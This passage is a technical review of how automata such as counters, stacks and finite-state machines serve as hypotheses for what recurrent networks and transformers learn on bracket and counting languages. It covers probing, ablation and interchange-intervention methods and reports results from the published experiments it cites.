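# Automata as Hypotheses for Neural Networks Trained on Bracket Matching and Counting

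## Automata, bracket languages and what it means to find one in a network

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of correctly balanced brackets. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For many languages, theorists know what kind of automaton is sufficient and what it has to remember as it reads: one of a fixed number of states, a running count, or a stack of unclosed brackets.

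Neural networks trained on the same languages come with no such account. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs are mostly right, but it is not obvious from the finished weights what procedure the network carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use automata as guesses about that procedure. For example, they suppose that a network trained on brackets keeps a count of the brackets still open. They look for that count in the network's internal activity, then change it and check whether the output changes as the automaton's would. Brackets and counting suit this work because the count and every other quantity in the automaton have known values at each position of each string.

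### Three machines

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads symbols, and has no other memory. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) writes it as a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F) of the states, the alphabet, the transition function, the starting state and the accepting states. For one pair of brackets nested at most two deep, three states are enough, and the state is the number of open brackets. On "(())" the machine goes 0 → 1 → 2 → 1 → 0 and accepts, because 0 is the accepting state. On "(((" it reaches state 2, has no transition for another opening bracket, and rejects. Deeper nesting needs more states, and whoever builds the machine must fix their number in advance.

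A *counter machine* is a finite-state machine with one or more integers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give one for a^n b^n, the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Its single counter goes up on a and down on b. It has three states: A while the a's last, B once the b's have begun, and a dead end R for strings in which an a turns up after a b. The string aabb produces

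(A, 0) → (A, 1) → (A, 2) → (B, 1) → (B, 0)

and the machine accepts, since it finishes in B with the counter at zero. The string aaba finishes in (R, 2), and the machine rejects. Because the counter has no ceiling, this one small machine handles every n. Weiss and colleagues let only the current symbol decide how a counter moves. The more general machine that Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, defines can also take the state into account and add constants other than one, which makes it strictly stronger: it can check that there are exactly twice as many b's as a's.

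A *pushdown automaton* has a stack, where the last item stored is the first removed. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes how it checks brackets. It pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it pops the top item and compares the types. After the first two symbols of "([])", the stack holds "(" with "[" above it. The "]" then pops "[", and the ")" pops "(". Both pairs match and the stack is empty, so the machine accepts. Two quantities from this procedure recur throughout the research. The *stack top* is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed. The *depth* is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far, which in this example is 1, 2, 1, 0 after each successive symbol.

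### Which language needs which machine

The Dyck languages consist of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-k has k bracket types and no limit on nesting depth, while Dyck-(k,D) limits the depth to D. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) introduced Shuffle-k into the study of neural networks. A Shuffle-k string interleaves k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket pair, so the brackets of each type must balance, but pairs of different types may cross.

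| Language | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | (())() | one counter |
| Dyck-k, two or more types | ([]) | a stack |
| Dyck-(k,D) | ([]), for D of 2 or more | finitely many states |
| Shuffle-k | ([)] | k counters |
| a^n b^n | aabb | one counter |
| a^n b^n c^n | aabbcc | two counters |

One counter is enough for Dyck-1 because, with a single bracket type, the stack could hold nothing but copies of "(", and only their number matters. The machine has to check that the count never drops below zero and that it ends there. With two types the order matters as well, and the string "([)]" brings out the difference:

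| Read so far | Round counter | Square counter | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | ( |
| ([ | 1 | 1 | ( [ |
| ([) | 0 | 1 | pops [, which does not match ) |
| ([)] | 0 | 0 | already rejected |

Neither counter goes negative and both finish at zero, so the string belongs to Shuffle-2. The stack rejects it at the third symbol. A third counter for total depth would not help, because the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0 for both "([)]" and "([])".

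Bounding the depth makes Dyck-k a finite-state language, because a stack that holds at most D items has only finitely many possible contents. Dyck-(2,3), with two bracket types and depth up to 3, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, and a machine can track them with one state for each. With 20 bracket types and depth up to 10, a size that some experimenters use, the number exceeds ten trillion. A small network that handles such a language cannot have a separate, unrelated code for every state, so a short stack is the more natural guess, even though the language is formally finite-state.

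### Counting and the Chomsky hierarchy

Linguists and computer scientists usually rank languages by the Chomsky hierarchy, in which each class contains the one before it. Finite-state machines recognise the regular languages, pushdown automata recognise the context-free languages, and the context-sensitive languages need more memory than a stack provides. Counter machines do not fit on this ladder. Weiss and colleagues note that counter languages "cut across" it, provided that the machine works in real time, taking one step per input symbol. (The restriction matters: with unlimited time, two counters can carry out any computation at all.)

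An automaton with two counters can recognise a^n b^n c^n, which no pushdown automaton can. The letter a raises the first counter, b lowers it and raises the second, and c lowers the second. The automaton's states check that the letters come in order. On aabbcc, the counter values are (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2), (0,1), (0,0).

A pushdown automaton can recognise palindromes with a marked centre, such as abbxbba, by pushing letters until the x and popping them afterwards. Weiss and colleagues prove that no counter machine of their kind can do this. After m letters there are 2^m possible first halves, and the machine must be in a different configuration for each one. But a machine with |Q| states and k counters, each moving by at most one per symbol, can reach no more than |Q| · (2m + 1)^k configurations. With three states and two counters, there are 2,048 possible halves after eleven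 letters and at most 1,587 configurations. Two different halves must therefore lead to the same configuration, so there is a palindrome and a non-palindrome that the machine either accepts together or rejects together. The argument also applies to Dyck-2, because eleven opening brackets of two types can form 2,048 different stacks, each with its own correct sequence of closing brackets.

A counter can also check the form of a string without storing its structure. In Merrill's example, one counter can confirm that a logical formula in prefix notation, where the operator comes before its arguments, is well formed. But Merrill proved that no real-time counter machine can determine whether the formula is true, because that depends on which arguments belong to which operator. So a network that reliably distinguishes well-formed strings from malformed ones might still have no record of how their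 parts are nested.

### Two kinds of network, two training tasks

A recurrent network works through a string much as an automaton does. At each step it combines the new symbol x_t with a vector carried over from the step before,

h_t = R(x_t, h_{t−1}),

where training sets the function R. Whatever the network retains of the string so far is in the vector it carries. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an additional memory cell that can act as a set of counters.

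A transformer carries no such vector forward from one symbol to the next. At each position, its attention mechanism scores the current token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The score for a token is the product of a *query* vector from the current position and a *key* vector from that token. Successive layers repeat this, each adding its result to a running vector for the position, called the *residual stream*. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, point out that a transformer starts its computation from scratch at each step and so cannot directly maintain a counter. It must recompute the count from the tokens. It also doesn't need to store a stack if its attention can directly select the token at the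 top of the stack.

Experimenters train both kinds of network in two main ways. In whole-string classification, the network reads a complete string and outputs the probability that the string belongs to the language. This is the task automata theory studies, but it gives the network only one bit of feedback per string, and it requires negative examples, which are strings outside the language. Random strings are too easy to spot, so Butoi and colleagues make half of their candidate negative examples by inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in strings from the language.

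The alternative is to predict, after every symbol, the set of symbols that may legally come next. For a prefix u this set contains each symbol a for which some continuation v makes uav a string of the language, plus an end marker if u is already complete. (Some experimenters leave the end marker out.) Training needs only good strings, and the feedback is much richer. It also makes plain which machine a task calls for. Suzgun and colleagues give the targets for "([])" under two languages. Opening brackets are always legal, so only the closing ones differ:

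| After reading | Legal closers in Dyck-2 | Legal closers in Shuffle-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ) | ) |
| ([ | ] | ) and ] |
| ([] | ) | ) |
| ([]) | none | none |

A stack and two counters differ only in the second row. Many experimenters, including Bhattamishra and colleagues, count a network as recognising a language if it predicts every set of allowed next symbols correctly. Butoi and colleagues object that theorems about automata concern accepting and rejecting strings, so success at a related task supports them only loosely. They trained networks with and without the extra next-symbol feedback and found that it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

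### What a mechanism hypothesis claims

Saying that a network "uses a stack" or "counts" can mean several things. The weakest claim, expressibility, is that some setting of the weights would make the architecture implement the automaton. Yao and colleagues proved a result of this kind by constructing transformers that handle Dyck-(k,D). Training may not produce such weights. Butoi and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(2,3) strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, half of them valid. The best of 40 transformers classified 82% correctly, while the best simple recurrent network reached 100%. The gap may have more to do with how a transformer encodes position than with brackets. Yao and colleagues' construction labels position i in a string of length n with i/n, and in their experiments the common sine-wave labels, which Butoi and colleagues used, generalised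 poorly to longer strings.

Two quite different procedures can produce the same outputs, so correct behaviour alone doesn't show which one a network uses. Yao and colleagues built two transformers for bracket strings of bounded depth. One cancels matched pairs from the inside out, layer by layer. The other computes the depth at each position and uses it to find the last unclosed bracket. Either design can be adapted to the other's task, and then no test string within the depth bound would tell them apart, though only one contains anything like a depth count. Longer or deeper strings do sometimes distinguish two hypotheses. For example, a network that has in effect memorised ten levels of depth will fail at the eleventh, where a true counter would keep working.

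A mechanism hypothesis is the claim that particular parts of the network's activations stand for particular variables of the machine, and that changing those parts changes the network's behaviour as changing the variables would change the machine's. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define this precisely in *Causal Abstraction*. An *alignment* assigns each variable of the algorithm its own portion of the network, with a rule for translating activation values into values of the variable. It ignores the rest of the network. The algorithm is a faithful description if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. A portion can be a single neuron or a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

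Suppose one unit of a recurrent network rises by 0.5 at each "(" and falls by 0.5 at each ")". The alignment reads depth as the unit's value divided by 0.5. If the hypothesis is right, setting the unit to 1.5 after a single "(" should make the network predict three closing brackets. If the network still predicts one, the unit tracks depth, but the network doesn't use it as its count. A test like this can expose the "just-so" stories that Geiger and colleagues warn against, which are plausible accounts with no connection to the model's internals.

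### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. For brackets, they record the activations after every symbol of many strings and fit the probe to predict the depth. Success shows only that the activations contain this information. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, probed the language model Pythia-1B on strings with two bracket types. A linear probe explained 86% of the variance in depth before the model had been trained. Random weights preserve much of the information in their input, and depth is a simple sum over that input. For the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, the variance explained rose from 3% to 68% during training.

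*Ablation* removes or neutralises part of the activity to see whether behaviour depends on it. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained probes for the depth of each bracket type in Shuffle-k, extracted the main direction w from each probe, and subtracted it from the network's activation vector h:

h′ = h − α(w · h)w,

where α sets the strength from none to full removal. On Shuffle-6, the share of strings with every prediction correct collapsed to almost nothing, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh edited only the final activations, just before the output, and did not re-run the transformer. The result therefore concerns how the network reads out its answer, and leaves open how it arrived at the depth.

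*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result on Dyck-(k,D). Probes could read depth from the activations, yet removing the depth directions barely affected the choice of closing bracket. The difference between the tasks helps reconcile the two findings. In Shuffle-k, the legal closing brackets are exactly those whose count is above zero, so the separate depths determine the answer. In Dyck-k, the type of the next closing bracket depends on the top of the stack, and total depth gives no information about it.

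*Attention knockout* is ablation applied to a single connection in a transformer. The experimenter sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero and no information passes directly between them. After "([]" the correct closing bracket is ")", and the relevant connection is from the current position to the initial "(", which is the top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues cut this connection in two-layer transformers and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they cut a random connection.

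*Activation patching*, unlike ablation, inserts activations from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a clean string, such as "([])", and on a corrupted copy with the first bracket changed to "[". Activations from the clean run are then copied into the corrupted run, one place at a time, to find where the right answer returns. Sharma and colleagues patched the position where the network makes its prediction, and found no recovery before the second layer's attention and full recovery after it. They concede that the full recovery is automatic, because once the clean vector is inserted after the last attention step, the rest of the computation at that position must reproduce the clean output. The informative result is the lack of recovery before that step, which shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

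Patching of this kind copies a whole vector. An *interchange intervention* copies only the part that the hypothesis assigns to one variable, and we can use the automaton to predict the result. For example, suppose a recurrent network has read "([" in one run and "[(" in another. We copy the part thought to hold the top of the stack from the second run into the first. If that part holds only the top, the stack in the first run should now contain two round brackets, and the network should predict ")" twice. If it holds the entire stack, the network will predict ")" and then "]". The second closing bracket therefore distinguishes the two hypotheses, which neither a probe nor a simple ablation would do.

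*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats a single swap on which the network and the algorithm disagree as a counterexample to an exact match. Trained networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report a degree of fit. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps on which the two give the same output. If round and square brackets are equally likely to be on top of the stack, the tops already match in half of all random pairs of strings. The swap should change nothing in those pairs, so even copying an irrelevant part of the network would score about 50%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of the method to language models, addresses this by focusing on pairs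 for which the intervention does change the output.

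## How an LSTM counts

An LSTM carries two vectors from one symbol to the next: a memory cell c, and a hidden state h from which the network makes its predictions. At each symbol x_t it computes three *gates*, f, i and o, and a candidate c̃ for what to add to the memory:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)

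It then updates the two vectors:

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

Training sets the weights W, U and b. The operator ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f therefore controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

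Weiss and colleagues pointed out that a single entry of c becomes a counter when the gates *saturate*, meaning that their inputs are so large that σ and tanh sit at the ends of their ranges:

| Operation | f | i | c̃ | New value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

The LSTM compares its counters with zero in the hidden state. Because tanh is steepest at zero, going from a count of 0 to 1 changes tanh(c) by 0.76, whereas going from 9 to 10 changes it by less than a ten-millionth. The network can easily detect whether a counter is at zero, which is all a counter machine needs, but it can't reliably compare two large counters.

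Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, followed this recipe to build an exact LSTM for a^n b^n by hand. Its memory has three entries, two of which hold a constant 1 while the third holds the count. The gates saturate because the weights are as large as 127 and 254. The gap between σ(127) and 1 is about 10^−55, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The output gate reveals the counter only while the network is reading b's. On "aaabbb", preceded by a start marker, the run goes as follows:

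| Symbol read | Candidate | Counter | Counter as seen in h | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | hidden | a, end |
| a | +1 | 1 | hidden | a, b |
| a | +1 | 2 | hidden | a, b |
| a | +1 | 3 | hidden | a, b |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0.96 | b |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | b |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 | end |

During the b's, the visible value is at least 0.76 until the string is complete and then drops to 0, however long the string is. The network made no errors for any n up to 1,500. (The arithmetic does set a ceiling eventually, since a 32-bit number stops registering an added 1 at about 16.8 million.)

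### Bounded values and tied gates

The simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990 has no gates and no separate memory cell:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

The hidden values of a simple tanh network all lie between −1 and 1, so any count has to fit into that range. Suppose that one unit adds 0.1 to its value at each a, subtracts 0.1 at each b, and then applies tanh. On "aaabbb" its values are 0.100, 0.197, 0.289, 0.186, 0.086 and −0.014. It doesn't return exactly to zero because tanh shrinks large values more than small ones. A long run of a's brings the value to about 0.61, after which more a's don't change it. Training can find steps small enough for the strings in the training set, but longer strings will still push the unit out of the range where it counts reliably.

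The network might instead store the count in binary across several units, with positive values for 1 and negative values for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that a network of this type cannot do this for a counter with three or more digits that goes up on one symbol and down on another. Tanh preserves signs, so each digit depends only on the sign of the sum inside the tanh. Subtracting the "down" sum from the "up" sum gives the same vector in every state. From 001, "up" must lead to 010 and "down" to 000, so the vector's middle entry must be positive. From 011, "up" must lead to 100 and "down" to 010, so the same entry must be negative, which is a contradiction.

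The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a close relative of the LSTM with this update:

h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ h̃_t

Here h̃ is again the output of a tanh. One gate, z, controls both how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. When z is 1, the old value is kept in full and nothing new is added. The result is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. An LSTM loses its counter in the same way if its designer ties the two gates by setting i = 1 − f.

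A GRU can still count upwards in a limited way. With z at one half and h̃ at zero, each symbol halves the stored value, giving 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. But the GRU cannot reverse this by doubling the value, so counting down would take a second unit and a comparison between the two. The gate would also have to stay at exactly one half, whereas every gate in the LSTM's counter is at one end of its range, where small disturbances hardly change it.

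Replacing tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the upper bound. Weiss and colleagues represent each counter in a ReLU network by two dimensions, one that grows with every increment and one that grows with every decrement, and test whether their difference is zero. On "aaabbb" the pair ends at (3, 3). But ReLU networks are hard to train because their values and gradients can explode.

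### What trained networks learn

Suzgun and colleagues trace the experiments to the 1990s, when researchers including Paul Rodriguez and Janet Wiles trained Elman networks on a^n b^n and similar languages. Most of those networks failed on strings not much longer than the ones they had trained on. In 2001, Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber had more success with LSTMs, which learned two context-free languages and one context-sensitive language.

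Weiss and colleagues tested whether a trained LSTM uses the counter their theory describes. They trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten dimensions to accept or reject whole strings, stopping once a network classified every held-out example correctly. The training strings went up to n = 100 for a^n b^n and n = 50 for a^n b^n c^n.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | correct up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many from n = 39, two too many from n = 98; rejects a^n b^n from n = 199 |
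| a^n b^n c^n | correct up to n = 100; rejects valid strings from n = 121 | accepts a^9 b^10 c^12; rejects valid strings from n = 64 |
| Test accuracy, a^n b^n | 100% | 87.0% |
| Test accuracy, a^n b^n c^n | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The accuracies come from test sets of 1,000 strings in which each letter's count was within two of the same n, so the invalid strings were nearly valid. The largest n was 200 for the first language and 150 for the second. The LSTM therefore scored perfectly on a^n b^n because the test strings were shorter than those on which it fails.

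On the longer string a^1000 b^1000, the LSTM gives the wrong answer, but plots of its memory cell clearly show certain dimensions rising during the a's and falling during the b's. On a^100 b^100 c^100, two dimensions behave like the two counters of the textbook machine. The GRU's plots are much harder to read. Some dimensions may count within a limited range, but they become erratic at around the 1,750th symbol of a^1000 b^1000.

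In both of those languages each counter goes up once and comes down once. Bracket strings can reverse direction any number of times, which Suzgun and colleagues call dynamic counting. They trained small networks, with three to eight hidden units, to predict the set of legal next symbols on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The networks were then tested on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. These are the median percentages over ten runs:

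| Language | Elman network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In further experiments, an LSTM with a single hidden unit learned Dyck-1, and one with two units learned Shuffle-2. In the eight-unit LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the memory entries rose and fell with the depths of the six bracket types. In other runs, some units counted the length of the string instead. As with the earlier plots, no intervention tested whether the predictions depend on these counts.

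Suzgun and colleagues generated the strings for both Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 from the same Dyck-2 grammar and gave the networks four hidden units for both tasks, so only the target predictions differed. The LSTM was almost perfect on Shuffle-2, whose targets two counters can produce. On Dyck-2, whose targets require a stack, it failed even at the training lengths, where its best run got 48% of the test strings right. The grammar never produces strings with crossing brackets, such as "([)]", so the Shuffle-2 score doesn't show how the network would handle them.

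Supplying the last missing bracket of a Dyck-2 string is an easier task that needs no stack. Only one bracket is still open, so a separate count for each type is enough to identify it. A four-unit LSTM learned to do this with perfect accuracy, and its memory seemed to show some complicated form of counting. The next section covers networks that handle several bracket types in nested order.

### How the count drifts

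Weiss and colleagues attribute their LSTM's failures to gates that do not fully saturate, and give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. After n a's and n b's, this counter stands at 0.01n instead of zero. At n = 49 the error is 0.49, half a downward step, so a^49 b^49 and a^49 b^50 leave the counter equally far from zero. At n = 98 the error is a full downward step, so a^98 b^99, which has one b too many, brings the counter exactly to zero.

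The trained LSTM made the same kind of mistake beyond n = 256, where it rejected a^n b^n and accepted a^n b^{n+1}. If its test for zero tolerated errors of up to half a step, its steps up and down must have differed by only about 0.002.

A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different kind of error, because the counter loses a fixed fraction of its value at each step. With f = 0.9999 and otherwise perfect steps, 500 opening brackets bring the counter to 488. It then reaches zero too early, at the 477th closing bracket, since the leak and the subtraction now both reduce it.

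El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, found signs of such a leak. They trained single-unit LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols, much as Suzgun and colleagues had done, then tested them on strings of 1,000 symbols. The LSTMs were still almost perfect at 100 symbols, but none of the ten got any 1,000-symbol string right. Their first error came at symbol 917 on average, compared with 872 for the ReLU networks and 473 for the GRUs. The only network to get any of the long strings right was a ReLU network, which got 4% of them.

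They also tested networks from various stages of training on a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, as they would if their counters leaked, and they did better on strings whose nesting depth repeatedly rose and fell by smaller amounts. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. ReLU networks mostly failed where the count should have reached zero, which suggests that they subtracted too little. A brief inspection found few LSTMs with any saturated gates. LSTMs with lower validation loss failed later in the string, but the loss fell ever more slowly during training, so training longer was not a practical solution.

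El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, study a simpler network than the LSTM, a single linear cell that multiplies its old value by U and then adds a for "(" or b for ")". The cell should end at zero exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, regardless of their order. El-Naggar et al. prove that this requires training to reach U = 1 and a = −b.

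The proof uses six short strings. The cell must not be at zero after "(" or ")" alone, so neither a nor b is zero. For "()" to end at zero, b + Ua must be zero, and since b is not zero, U cannot be zero. Both "(())" and "()()" must end at zero too, so their final values must be equal:

b + Ub + U²a + U³a = b + Ua + U²b + U³a

Because U is not zero, this simplifies to b − a = U(b − a), so either U = 1 or a = b. If a = b, then b + Ua = 0 gives U = −1, and the cell would wrongly return to zero after "((". So U = 1 and a = −b.

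Trained cells came close to these values but did not reach them. Cells without a bias term, trained on strings of 8 symbols to classify whether the bracket difference was positive, scored 100% at that length, 96.9% at 20 symbols and 92.7% at 50. Training on longer strings brought the weights closer to the exact conditions.

*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single ReLU cell needs the same two conditions and a positive a. Because the cell's value cannot go below zero, even a cell that meets the conditions exactly cannot count surplus closing brackets. It therefore accepts "())" and recognises a slightly looser language than Dyck-1. The paper's trained cells never met the conditions exactly either.

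### Near misses in the test set

An inexact counter may go unnoticed if the invalid strings are easy to reject. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs to classify strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with three kinds of invalid string. For comparison, they left some LSTMs with random weights and trained only the final classifier. The mean accuracies on a^n b^n c^n over ten runs were:

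| Invalid strings | Fully trained LSTM | Random LSTM, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| A limited number of edits from a valid string | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses, such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n | 74.4% | 74.5% |

On near misses, training the whole network was on average no better than training only a classifier on top of random weights. Results varied widely between runs, though, and the best fully trained LSTM reached 87.5%, compared with 75.6% for the best one with random weights. In networks trained on Dyck-1, the researchers saw that the memory cell counted a run of opening brackets but lost the count when a closing bracket arrived.

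They also blame the hidden state, which saturates while the memory cell is still counting, so the classifier can no longer distinguish neighbouring counts. Saturation would hurt a network whose count ends up far from zero. It should matter less for a counter that works as intended, because its count returns to near zero, where tanh separates the values well.

Weiss and colleagues also used near misses, and their LSTM scored 98.6% on the same language. But their longest test strings were about three times as long as their longest training strings, while Dave and colleagues' were more than twelve times as long. Weiss and colleagues' network was also larger, with ten dimensions to Dave and colleagues' six. Both results are compatible with a counter that is accurate enough near the training lengths but drifts on longer strings.

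### Training for an exact counter

Training might miss the exact counter because the search is poor, or because the training objective does not reward it. Lan and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing their hand-built LSTM with trained ones of the same size. They tried 3,360 training configurations on strings with n up to about 21. The best network was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. The counter in its memory fell short of 73 on the way up and dropped below zero at the end.

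The two networks had practically the same training loss, 0.358. In the distribution that generated the strings, the chance of n being 73 or more is 0.7^73, or about one in 200 billion, so errors at that length have almost no effect on the training loss. Standard *regularization*, which penalizes large weights to discourage overfitting, favors the flawed network because the exact counter needs large weights to saturate its gates. With a mild penalty on the weights' absolute size (L1), the exact counter's total loss was 250, compared with 17 for the flawed network.

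Lan and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on *minimum description length* (MDL). It is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with the network's help. A weight takes few bits if it is a simple fraction, whatever its size, so 127 takes fewer bits than a small number with many digits. The exact network scored 3,920 and the trained one 5,880, where lower is better. The researchers could examine only networks close to these two, so another network might score better than the exact one but count less accurately.

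The MDL objective has no usable gradient, so networks can't be trained on it by gradient descent. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had instead used a genetic algorithm, mutating and selecting small networks over as many as 25,000 generations. From 500 example strings, the search found a network for a^n b^n with a single counting unit, which adds 2 for each a and subtracts 1 at every symbol, for a net change of +1 for an a and −1 for a b. Because these steps are exact, the researchers could prove that the network is correct for every n, and they did the same for a^n b^n c^n. They also proved that their Dyck-1 network never allows a closing bracket at depth zero or an end marker while brackets remain open.

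The best conventionally trained network in that study scored 99.8% on a^n b^n, but a network that kept predicting b and never predicted the end of the string would score about the same. This is because the score was calculated over individual predictions, and the test strings contained more than 500 b's on average.

The evolved network for a^n b^n c^n also shows that a network can count differently from the textbook machine. The textbook machine's second counter compares the number of b's with the number of c's. The evolved network's second counter goes down by a third for every a and every b, and up by two thirds for every c. On valid strings both counters return to their starting value at the last c, so a researcher who looked only for the textbook counter might miss the evolved one.

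Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether an exact counter would survive further training by starting ordinary gradient descent from exact networks. On Dyck-1, the test loss rose from 0.8% above the theoretical optimum to 5.0% with an L1 penalty, 4.4% with a penalty on squared weights (L2), and 1.0% with no penalty. For a^n b^n, the changes were at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

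When a genetic algorithm trained the Dyck-1 network and could also change its architecture, MDL kept the network within 0.1% of the optimum, while the alternatives ended 7.5% to 15.1% above it. The Dyck-1 test strings had at most ten symbols, so these figures mainly reflect worse probabilities on short strings and give little evidence of how far the altered networks could still count. The genetic search took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, while gradient descent took under an hour on a personal computer.

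*Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata* (Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández, 2024) instead builds the automaton into the network. This approach makes the network easier to interpret but doesn't test whether an ordinary network would learn a counter on its own.

### Newer recurrent networks

State-space models such as Mamba have revived interest in recurrent networks. They update their state linearly, so what they can remember is limited by the update's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state. Most recent work concerns *parity*, the task of deciding whether a symbol has occurred an odd number of times. *Refit the Probe* (2026), in its survey of earlier results, reports that a linear network with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity. Negative eigenvalues make it possible, because multiplying by −1 flips the state's sign at each occurrence. Mamba-3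 uses complex numbers for the same purpose.

*Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) combines Mamba with a layer whose updates rotate the state without shrinking it, and proves that the hybrid can recognise a broad class of finite-state languages that includes parity. As with the LSTM, a model that can represent a solution may not learn it. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) trained models on finite-state tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. No standard design, including Mamba, generalised perfectly on every task. On an arithmetic task, the best of 96 Mamba runs reached only 91.6% accuracy even at the training lengths.

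Parity requires counting modulo two, which takes only two states, so these results do not show whether such models learn an open-ended counter. The requirements differ even in a single linear cell, where parity needs the state to be multiplied by −1 at each occurrence of the counted symbol, while El-Naggar and colleagues' bracket counter needs a factor of exactly +1 at every step.

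## Finite states and stacks in recurrent networks

Counters record how many brackets are open but not their order. After both "([" and "[(", the counter for each bracket type is at one, but the first string needs "]" next and the second needs ")". A recurrent network that closes nested brackets correctly must therefore store more than counts. It might have a separate internal state for every possible stack, or keep the stack itself in memory, with a place for each open bracket.

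### One state for every stack

A finite-state machine for Dyck-(k,D) needs one live state, meaning a state from which the string can still end correctly, for every possible stack. There are k^d stacks of d brackets, so with two or more bracket types the number of live states is

1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

This gives the 15 states already counted for Dyck-(2,3) and 10,778,947,368,421 (about 10^13) for Dyck-(20,10). Each machine also needs a dead state for strings that have broken a rule.

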